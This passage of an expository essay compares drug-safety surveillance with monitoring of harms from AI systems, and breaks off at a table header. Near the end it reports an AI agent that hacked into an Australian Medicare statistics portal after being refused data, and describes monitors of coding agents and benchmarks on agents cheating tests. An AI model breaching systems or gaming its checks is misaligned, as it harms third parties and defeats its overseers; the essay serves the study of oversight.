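
In November 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding rates with dabigatran did "not appear to be higher" than with warfarin. In fact they looked much lower. Gut bleeding was 1.6 to 2.2 times as frequent among people starting warfarin as among those starting dabigatran, and bleeding inside the skull was 2.1 to 3.0 times as frequent. The FDA acknowledged that the analysis had not adjusted for age or other illnesses, and that nobody had checked the diagnosis codes against medical records. By then about 725,000 Americans had received dabigatran from a pharmacy.

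Eighteen months later the FDA published a second study, of more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or older. This one matched people starting dabigatran with similar people starting warfarin. This time the dabigatran group had 28% more gut bleeding (95% confidence interval 14% to 44%), but 66% less bleeding inside the skull, 20% fewer clot-related strokes and 14% fewer deaths. The agency still considered dabigatran's benefits greater than its risks and did not change the label.

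The FDA gave two reasons for the reversal. Only 64% of the roughly 10,600 dabigatran users in the first analysis were over 65, and the approval trial had suggested that dabigatran's extra risk of gut bleeding grows with age. The first analysis also did not allow rigorous adjustment for differences between the patients.

The second reason probably matters more. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* compared 79,265 people starting dabigatran or warfarin and found that those on dabigatran tended to be younger, with healthier kidneys and hearts and fewer earlier bleeds in the upper gut. Doctors were giving the new drug to the patients least likely to bleed. This left a comparison group at higher risk of bleeding, because the people now starting warfarin were older and sicker than those who had started it before dabigatran was available. Before adjustment, the rate of major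 bleeding per 1,000 person-years was 48 for dabigatran, 78 for these warfarin patients and 61 for the earlier ones.

Evidence against the reassuring result already existed. An NHS summary of *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel Program With Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that, in the combined trials, the risk of gut bleeding was 41% higher with dabigatran than with warfarin. In 2012 the FDA had called its Mini-Sentinel result consistent with the largest of these trials. That description was wrong for gut bleeding, though fair for serious bleeding overall, which was similar for the two drugs.

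The FDA was probably right that the surge of case reports exaggerated the danger. An NEJM blog post quotes Ross Southworth and colleagues calling the surge "a salient example of stimulated reporting". But the reports also reflected a real harm, and the agency used a weak analysis to set them aside. In a 2015 passage quoted by Mad in America, two other critics, Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg, found "no credible evidence" that electronic health data could reliably reveal drug risks nobody had found by other means.

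### Checking whether an analysis could have found the harm

One safeguard is a negative control, an outcome that the drug cannot plausibly affect. Neither warfarin nor dabigatran, for example, should change the risk of pneumonia. If the FDA had found that people starting warfarin were also hospitalized with pneumonia twice as often as people starting dabigatran, it would have known that the warfarin group was frailer, and that this difference might explain the lower bleeding rate with dabigatran.

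Researchers have used this method to expose false reassurance before. They had credited flu vaccination with preventing a large share of all winter deaths among older people. *Evidence of Bias in Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) examined the weeks before flu arrived, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented a flu death. Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people in those weeks, and 44% less likely during the flu season. Healthier people were getting vaccinated, and researchers using the standard analysis had attributed much of their better health to the vaccine.

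A negative control only detects a bias that affects both the control outcome and the outcome being studied. Frailty raises the risk of both pneumonia and bleeding, but a history of stomach ulcers may raise only the risk of bleeding. Analysts therefore use several negative controls where they can. They can also add a positive control, a harm already known to be real, and check that the analysis finds it. The higher rate of gut bleeding in the trials would have served as a positive control, and Mini-Sentinel's analysis would have failed to find it.

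A power calculation estimates how likely a study was to detect a harm of a given size. Follow-up in the Medicare study averaged about 100 days per patient. If the 10,600 dabigatran users in Mini-Sentinel had similar follow-up, and had gut bleeds at the same rate as its warfarin users (3.5 per 100,000 days), about 38 of them would have had a gut bleed. A 28% increase would make that about 48. Counts of this size vary so much by chance that Mini-Sentinel would have had only about a 40% probability of a statistically significant result, even with perfectly matched patients and unlimited warfarin users for comparison. It would have needed roughly 28,000 dabigatran users to raise that probability to 80%.

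When an agency publishes a study's statistical power next to a negative result, readers can judge how much the result should reassure them. "We found no increase, and would have missed a 28% increase more often than not" is much less comforting than "rates do not appear to be higher". But power calculations account only for chance error. A larger Mini-Sentinel study with the same unadjusted comparison would have produced a more precise estimate that was still wrong.

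### Reviewers who rely on the software

Automation bias makes a person who checks the software's work less likely to catch what it misses. People with this bias either follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software did not point it out. Only the second error involves silence, and an old laboratory experiment measured it directly.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when a gauge needed attention but missed a few events. Students without the aid caught 97% of those events, while students with it caught 59%, although the gauges were accurate and they could have read them at any time.

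Experienced professionals are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly classified about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced correctly classified 82% and 46%.

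Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. The doctors given this flawed advice had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, against 84.9% for those whose advice was sound. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice on those three cases rather than from being misled.

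Reliance on software may also weaken the skills that reviewers need when it fails. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were not randomised, and changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

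None of these people worked in drug safety. CIOMS acknowledges that there is limited experience with testing people and AI together in pharmacovigilance. The GPT-4 pilot, for instance, did not measure how many errors the employees overlooked. It is reasonable to expect drug-safety staff to behave like radiologists and pilots, but the size of the effect could be quite different because drug-safety staff usually have more time than pilots and read text instead of watching gauges.

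CIOMS considers language models a particular danger because they can invent details that fit smoothly into a coherent account. It also warns of the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct output because it is unexpected. A reviewer who always overruled the software on surprising cases would discard the ones that could reveal a new harm.

### Why people miss rare errors

As software improves, its remaining mistakes get harder for people to catch, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task that resembles screening luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

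The effect also appears in ordinary hospital work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%.

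If these rates held for checking case reports, better software would still leave fewer errors. Of 10,000 data fields, a program that gets 10% wrong makes 1,000 errors, and a reviewer who misses 16% of them leaves 160. A program that gets 1% wrong makes 100, and a reviewer who misses 30% of them leaves 30. But an organisation that found its reviewers caught 84% of the worse program's errors would be wrong to promise the same rate for the better one.

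Looking for a tool in a picture is a different task from comparing a form with a doctor's letter, so the numbers themselves should not carry over. CIOMS relies on the visual research when it suggests that highly accurate systems may need special monitoring, but cites no comparable experiment with case reports.

### Drift and updates

A detector that worked well at launch can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the reports change. A new app may bring in more reports from patients, or a new kind of product may arrive. This is called drift, and it can be hard to notice when reviewers see only the items the software flags.

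Suppose a program sorts case reports by seriousness, and 100 serious ones arrive each month. It flags 120 reports, of which 90 are serious, so its recall is 90% and its precision 75%. A year later, more patients are reporting in everyday language that the program handles badly. It now flags 80 reports, including 60 of the 100 serious ones, so recall has fallen to 60% and 40 serious reports a month go unread. The change still looks like an improvement, because precision is unchanged and the reviewers have a third less to read.

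Drift towards too many alerts is easier to notice than drift towards too few, because staff complain about excessive alerts, as the Michigan nurses did about the sepsis model, but not about missing ones.

The AUC, the usual summary of how well a model ranks patients by risk, may not reveal drift either. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict kidney damage in hospital patients and tested them on data from each of the following nine years. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before, so their AUCs held up, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. With a fixed alert threshold, this would produce more and more false alerts. If the models had instead come to underestimate the risk, the system would fail to flag more of the patients it was meant to catch.

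An update can cause the same problem more suddenly, for example when a supplier replaces a language model or MedDRA's terms change. CIOMS recommends that organisations focus their checks on whatever has changed, and keep a set of inputs with known correct outputs to run after every modification. By the rule of three, a new version that passes all 200 known cases could still have a true error rate of 1.5% on similar cases, and the test doesn't measure its accuracy on kinds of report that the set leaves out.

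A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so it might pass over a report today that it would have flagged yesterday. CIOMS advises measuring how stable the output is, and notes that forcing a model to repeat the same answer only hides the instability.

### Harms without precedent

Software that learns from old reports may handle a new kind of harm badly. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, discuss this danger in programs that take in and process case reports. They borrow the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an event with a huge impact that nobody predicted but that seems predictable afterwards.

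Their main point is that a harm can surprise doctors without looking strange to software. They separate medical outliers, which contradict what doctors believe at the time, from data outliers, which arrive in reports unlike the earlier ones. Their examples differ in how much they would trouble a program:

| Harm | Unusual in the data? | Medically unexpected? |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, and a form of bowel blockage | Only in the number of reports | No |
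| Cisapride, a stomach drug, and disturbed heart rhythm | Only in the number of reports | Yes |
| Practolol, a heart drug, and scarring of the abdominal lining | Yes, a new condition that doctors described in vague terms | Yes |
| Silicone breast implants and possible immune disorders | Reports were late or missing | Yes |

Software should handle the first two cases, because the reports used familiar terms and only their number was unusual. Practolol is harder because the condition was new, and a program trained to choose the nearest existing code could scatter the reports among several unrelated terms. For the implants, Kjoersvik and Bate concede that no program can make up for reports that were never submitted.

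They also describe how a helpful program could destroy evidence. One that looks for duplicates might treat a sudden cluster of similar reports as copies of a single case. The Uppsala centre's older duplicate finder made a similar mistake with the reports from two African countries. A program that corrects likely typing errors might mistake a real and dangerous overdose for a typo and change it.

Their simplest proposal is that a program should always be able to return "requires human review" instead of the least bad option. They also want organisations to set limits in advance on how far the data or the program's performance may shift before people take over, and to retrain the program after a fixed time if nothing has crossed those limits.

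The first remedy works only if the program can detect cases it cannot handle reliably, and the translation model that Hakim and colleagues tested did not. Kjoersvik and Bate wrote an opinion paper and did not test their proposals. Both worked for drug companies, and an industry body paid for the work that led to the paper, so they had some interest in concluding that automation is manageable. Their classification is still useful because it identifies the harms for which more automation would not help.

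### Planted errors, samples and second models

CIOMS suggests several ways to check both the software and its reviewers, but reports no trial of any of them in drug safety. The evidence therefore has to come from other fields or from arithmetic.

The first safeguard is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. CIOMS proposes doing this in training, with simulated false positives. That teaches people to reject a wrong alert but gives them no practice at noticing a missing one, so an organisation worried about missed reactions should also plant reports from which the software has dropped a reaction. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) offers some experimental support. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses, and most of them failed. But after a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback,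 people went on searching well when targets were rare again.

Planting errors in live work would also measure how many the reviewers miss, as the mammography experiment did. If they catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 82%. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are cruder than the ones a language model makes, because reviewers find crude errors more easily. The organisation also has to remove every planted report before it reaches the database.

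A second check is to have people read a random sample of what the software did not flag. This directly estimates how much it missed, and works well when misses are fairly common. If 5% of the reports that a program classes as non-serious are serious, a sample of 100 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one. Once such errors appear, CIOMS recommends reading every report in the non-serious group until someone understands the cause.

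Sampling works badly for signals because they are rare. In the invented database at the start, the detector left 94,925 drug-event pairs unflagged, 20 of them harmful. A sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of including one. If it included none, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged pairs could still be harmful. That is about 950 pairs, and the detector had found only 80. Reviewers would have to read about 13,200 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a single miss. They can do better by sampling more heavily just below the alert threshold or among new drugs, but they learn less about the rest.

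CIOMS also expects organisations to check less as their confidence in a system grows. That is sensible if the early checks covered enough cases to reveal a problem. A hundred checks that find no errors are still compatible with an error rate of 3%, and a long run without complaints is no evidence that the system works if nobody was looking at the items it didn't flag.

The third check is a second model that runs alongside the first. Kjoersvik and Bate recommend making the two as independent as possible. If two detectors each have 50% recall and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent, together they find 75% of harms. When neither raises an alert, a 10% prior probability of harm falls to 3.0%, compared with 5.5% for one detector. But the share of harmless drugs flagged nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If both detectors miss the same harms, they still find only 50% of harms, and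 silence from both is no more reassuring than silence from one.

Comparing two models' results also gives an estimate of how many harms both have missed. Suppose the first model finds 60 real harms and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second model has found half of the first one's harms, which suggests that it finds about half of all harms, so the total should be about 100. Together they have found 80, leaving about 20 unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. But if some harms are hard for both models to detect, the overlap is misleadingly large and more than 20 are missing.

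Two models that use the same database will always miss some of the same harms. Golder and colleagues' review reports gains from combining hospital notes with case reports, which suggests that a second data source may help more than a second algorithm.

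## Reporting systems for harms caused by AI

AI products can also harm people after they go on sale. In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring deployed health algorithms with methods adapted from pharmacovigilance. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) sets out five principles for this work: keep evaluating products after approval, collect case reports, standardise the data, find out what caused each error, and tell users about known harms.

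If a program that reads chest X-rays overlooked a collapsed lung, a nurse, the patient, the hospital or the developer could file a case report under the proposal. Automatic logs show what the program did but not what was happening in the clinic, so the report would add the working conditions, the sequence of events, the software version and the equipment that produced the image. All hospitals would use the same terms, so that two hospitals with the same fault could recognise that they shared it.

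To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors check whether the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient took it again. If software misreads an X-ray, engineers can do the equivalent by running it again on the same image, then changing one component at a time until the error disappears. This is in some ways a better test than the medical one, because it puts no patient at risk and engineers can repeat it as often as they like.

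The developer would also retest the product on data from other hospitals and later years, and publish a leaflet listing the product's known errors by seriousness and frequency. The frequencies would be hard to supply, because case reports about software would not show how often people had used it. A drug leaflet can call a side effect "common", meaning it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, because trials counted everyone who took the drug.

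Balendran and colleagues did not test their scheme, but parts of it already exist:

| Part of the drug system | Medical AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | An FDA database of device reports | Voluntary databases, largely of news stories |
| Standard vocabulary | Codes for devices in general | No agreed codes |
| Duty to report | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The gravest incidents, for the largest developers |
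| Denominator | Missing from the reports | In companies' usage logs |
| Causality test | Mostly the manufacturer's own investigation | Rerunning the model, if the company kept the version and the input |
| Power to withdraw | Recalls | Mostly the company's own decision |

### What the FDA's device reports contain

In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Individual doctors and patients can report but do not have to.

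*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. EudraVigilance receives that many drug reports in about five hours. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of the 943. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% looks too high, because the four product categories with the most reports account for only 82% in the paper's table.

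The number of reports about a product is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* notes that the maker of one radiotherapy planning program reported minor issues to the FDA more than 90 times, which probably reflects diligence. A system that relays patients' heart readings to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

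Many of the reports contain too little information to investigate. None of the 943 gave the event's location, and about a third gave no date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general. The reports included two deaths, both of glucose meter users, and in both cases the report indicated that the meter was not to blame. One injury report concerned a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, but the company traced the error to a human analyst.

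Other studies also had difficulty telling whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices and classed 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 reports, 82% of which involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm, so investigating only the algorithm would miss most of the reported problems.

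Some faults cannot appear in a case report. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program greatly overestimates the risk, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A single case cannot reveal drift either. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose precision fell over time. Detecting such a decline requires comparing many predictions with patients' outcomes. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a product's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it.

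### Devices with no reports

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found no safety reports for 826 of them. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, just over half of the 43 recalls in the study. The companies or the FDA may have learned of these problems in another way, or the search may have missed reports that used a different product name.

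Hardian Health, a consultancy, counted 244 stand-alone AI products in ten categories that had never had a report or a recall. The count is not quite right, since Babic and colleagues found two reports in one of those categories, software that flags urgent scans. But so few reports is still hard to believe. If just one of the products had checked 10,000 scans, 500 of them with an urgent finding, and detected 95% of those findings, it would have missed 25. Radiologists would have caught some of these, and would have had little reason to report an error that did no harm. Hardian Health considers two explanations other than underreporting, that nobody uses the products or that they are perfectly safe, and reasonably rejects both.

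Recalls show that the FDA and manufacturers use their power to withdraw products. According to MedTech Dive, a study of 950 AI devices found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The FDA also counts corrections, such as software updates, as recalls, so a recalled device may stay in use. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, but the difference became uncertain after the researchers adjusted for other device features.

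### ECRI and the hospitals

The FDA has begun to look for a better method than waiting for reports. It asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and has since given a contract to ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on patient safety. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices over time where clinicians use them, and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals.

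ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to AI, and has started to receive reports. The two projects could complement each other, because measuring performance across all patients can reveal a poorly calibrated or drifting model, while people can report unusual failures that nobody thought to measure.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to settle in advance who has the authority to act when a device fails. One person may need to override a single result, another to suspend the device across a unit, and someone has to decide when it is safe to switch it back on. French regulators had the evidence against benfluorex for a decade without acting on it, so assigning this authority is at least as important as collecting more reports.

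### Advice from chatbots

The reporting system for medical devices does not cover the AI that most people use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, and apparently none of them uses generative AI. If a general chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice, the case may still reach a regulator through the reporting system for drugs.

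Drug-safety specialists in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne address adverse drug reactions that followed advice from generative AI in *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, *Therapies*, 2026). France's regional drug-safety centres are well placed to notice such cases because they already receive reports from doctors and patients.

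A drug database is a poor place to count harms from chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week, which is a dangerous overdose. A valid drug report does not have to include where the patient got the advice. The case would add to the count for methotrexate, and an analyst could connect it with the chatbot only if the reporter had asked for the source of the advice and recorded it.

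### Incident databases and reporting laws

The closest equivalents to VigiBase for AI in general are public, searchable databases such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving algorithms and automation. Both accept a wide range of harms but depend largely on news coverage, so publicity skews them even more than it skews drug reports. Faulty software in a benefits office may get no coverage, while a strange failure by a famous chatbot may get dozens of articles.

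*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI Incident Database with ten American reporting systems in fields such as medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. The AI database is public, and reporting to it is voluntary and brings no formal legal protection, so an engineer who reports an employer's AI takes a risk. Pilots who report a safety problem, by contrast, get some immunity from penalties, including suspension of their licence.

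Laws can require companies to disclose incidents that journalists would never hear about. The table compares the main AI incident reporting laws with the rules for medical devices and medicines.

| Rule | Who must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Such developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |
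| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general models with systemic risk | Providers | "Without undue delay" |
| US device rules | Manufacturers | 30 days, or 5 if urgent |
| EU drug rules | Companies | 15 days if serious, 90 if not |

Deadlines for reporting AI incidents are as short as those for drugs, or shorter, but American AI law covers far fewer events. A drug company must report a single patient's suspected reaction even if the drug may not have caused it. SB 53 mainly covers deaths and injuries that follow a loss of control or the theft of a model, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and disruption of critical infrastructure.

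Gailmard and colleagues argue that reporting should at first be mandatory only for severe incidents and voluntary for the rest, because too many minor reports could overwhelm the agency. Europe's experience with non-serious drug reports partly supports them, since most of the extra alerts could have come from the larger number of reports alone. But a narrow duty would exclude incidents that did little damage though they could have done much more, and these often reveal a danger with the least harm.

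### The Medicare portal

One such incident occurred in Australia on 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

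| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know by about this date | 92 |
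| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Almost two thirds of the 83 days before its email had passed by the time this search produced a record. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part, because the deadline period starts only when a company knows of the breach. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but Australia would still have waited 57 days. A 15-day deadline would have saved 14 days.

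The two American laws probably would not have helped. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and SB 53 would probably not have covered a breach in which nobody was hurt. Reports under SB 53 also go to Californian officials, not to the foreign government whose website an agent has entered. The incident databases could not have listed the breach before September because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known that an AI agent was responsible.

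The way OpenAI reported the breach caused further delay. It wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, under the heading "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They then spent several days checking it before senior officials heard about it.

The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He still called the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable. A government taskforce will examine whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws are adequate. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister also thought OpenAI had taken too long to report the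 breach.

The Australian agency has itself been slow to report data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator under a legal scheme. In 117 cases (71%), the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. OpenAI had no clear duty to tell Australia but did so about 29 days after recording the incident, so a legal duty may achieve little if nobody enforces it.

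### Changing versions

Critics can object that the drug system is hard to copy for AI, partly because AI products keep changing. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so a regulator can add a report from 1998 to one from 2026. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. If a product has 12 reports of the same error, two for each of six versions, no version reaches the minimum of three reports that several alert rules require. If the regulator combines all 12, it could blame the current version for a fault that the company has already fixed.

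Reporting systems for AI should record the product's version in every report and count reports both by version and for the whole product. Investigators can then compare reports from before and after an update. According to the news investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Johnson & Johnson unit announced in 2021 that it had added AI to a device that guides surgeons operating on the sinuses. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

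Such a jump in reports justifies an investigation but cannot show that the AI was at fault. The second period is longer, and surgeons may have used the device more often during it. Engineers could learn more by running both versions on the same scans, though drug researchers cannot do the equivalent with a patient. The test works only if the company has kept the old version and the original inputs. With a language model, engineers would also have to repeat the test many times because the answers vary.

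### No agreed codes

Drug reports are coded using MedDRA, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, found that the main international vocabularies for medical devices had no terms for AI and that most regulators' databases did not mark which devices used it. The FDA keeps a list of AI devices by hand, but Ong and colleagues doubted whether some of them belonged there. Elsewhere, manufacturers often decide whether to describe a device as AI, so the label may depend on marketing.

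Existing codes for device problems are still useful. Ren and colleagues sorted safety notices using an international list of device problems with 27 broad categories, and two researchers working independently agreed well (kappa 0.80). However, the list lacks detail, because one category covers every kind of software problem.

A single vocabulary may not be feasible for general AI, since a chatbot that encourages self-harm has little in common with an agent that breaks into a website. Agencies could start with simpler questions. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the FDA sorts events by how serious they were, whether anyone had seen them before, and whether the product caused them. An agency could answer the first two questions for almost any AI incident without a technical dictionary.

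### Who holds the logs

Companies hold most of the evidence about harms caused by their AI systems. Drug regulators also depend on companies for most of their reports, but a patient who gets a rash knows which pills she took, and her doctor can report the case without asking the manufacturer. Someone wrongly refused coverage by an insurer's software may not know that AI was involved, and often only the company can look up what its system did.

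Regulators could require companies to keep their logs for a fixed period, search them for specified kinds of incident, and let outside auditors repeat the search. They could also use automated monitors of AI agents to flag incidents as they happen. Without these requirements, a company that never searches its logs will have nothing to report and will look safer than a company that searches them.

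The logs also count every use, which drug regulators' case reports have never done. Suppose version A of a medical chatbot has 40 reports of dangerous advice and version B has 30, and the logs show that people consulted A two million times and B 500,000 times. The rates are then 20 reports per million consultations for A and 60 for B. Although B has fewer reports, it gives dangerous advice three times as often, provided that users of both versions are equally likely to report it.

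Reviewers can avoid that condition by reading a sample of the logged cases themselves. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such an audit in 16 Kenyan clinics where staff used a language model. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient encounters and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those 115, the recommendation reached the patient's final record, so clinicians had apparently stopped fewer than half. The model also fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters, a benefit that a system based on reports of harm would not have recorded.

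Knowing how often a model gives bad advice doesn't establish how often people are injured. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the model. Logs can miss injuries because they end when the conversation or task does, and an injury may come weeks later in a different hospital. To count injuries, someone has to link the logs to medical records, as Mini-Sentinel did with prescriptions and diagnoses, and then deal with the same confounding that made dabigatran look safe.

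## What carries over to AI systems that monitor AI systems and organisations

AI agents produce far more logs than people can read, so developers use other AI models to check the logs. Drug safety offers lessons for these monitors, but the strength of the evidence varies. Some lessons are measured, meaning someone has tested them on AI systems or companies. Others are inferred from arithmetic or from evidence in another field, and the rest are conjectural, meaning plausible but untested.

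### What a monitor reads

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending data. Its log can contain the user's instructions, the actions and their results, the agent's messages, and the reasoning it wrote before acting. Developers have to choose how much of the log the monitor reads.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user to approve each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor, called auto mode, that now makes most of these decisions. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent might prepare a command to delete them from a shared server. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project's own code without a check, but a separate model checks deletions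 on a shared server.

That model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and checks each action against more than 20 rules, such as those against destroying data or sending it to outsiders. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and is told to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning in writing, which removes most of the false alerts. Here it should block the command, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

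Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the monitor judges the agent by its actions. The monitor did worse when Anthropic added the explanations and the results of the actions.

OpenAI made the opposite choice. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions, but only after the agent has acted. It can stop a conversation but cannot undo what the agent has done. The customer's staff then compare the agent's actions with the work they wanted. OpenAI warns that a flag means only that someone should review the actions, so it is equivalent to a statistical alert in drug safety, not a signal. The monitor does not cover every way of connecting to OpenAI's models, so a customer who receives no alerts may have had no monitoring.

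### Published error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested it with 128 deliberately ambiguous instructions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the detailed counts from that independent test.

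Other researchers have tested models as monitors outside any product. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) examined whether a monitor can tell an agent that games its score from one that simply fails at the task.

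| Test | Harmful items | Recall | Harmless items flagged |
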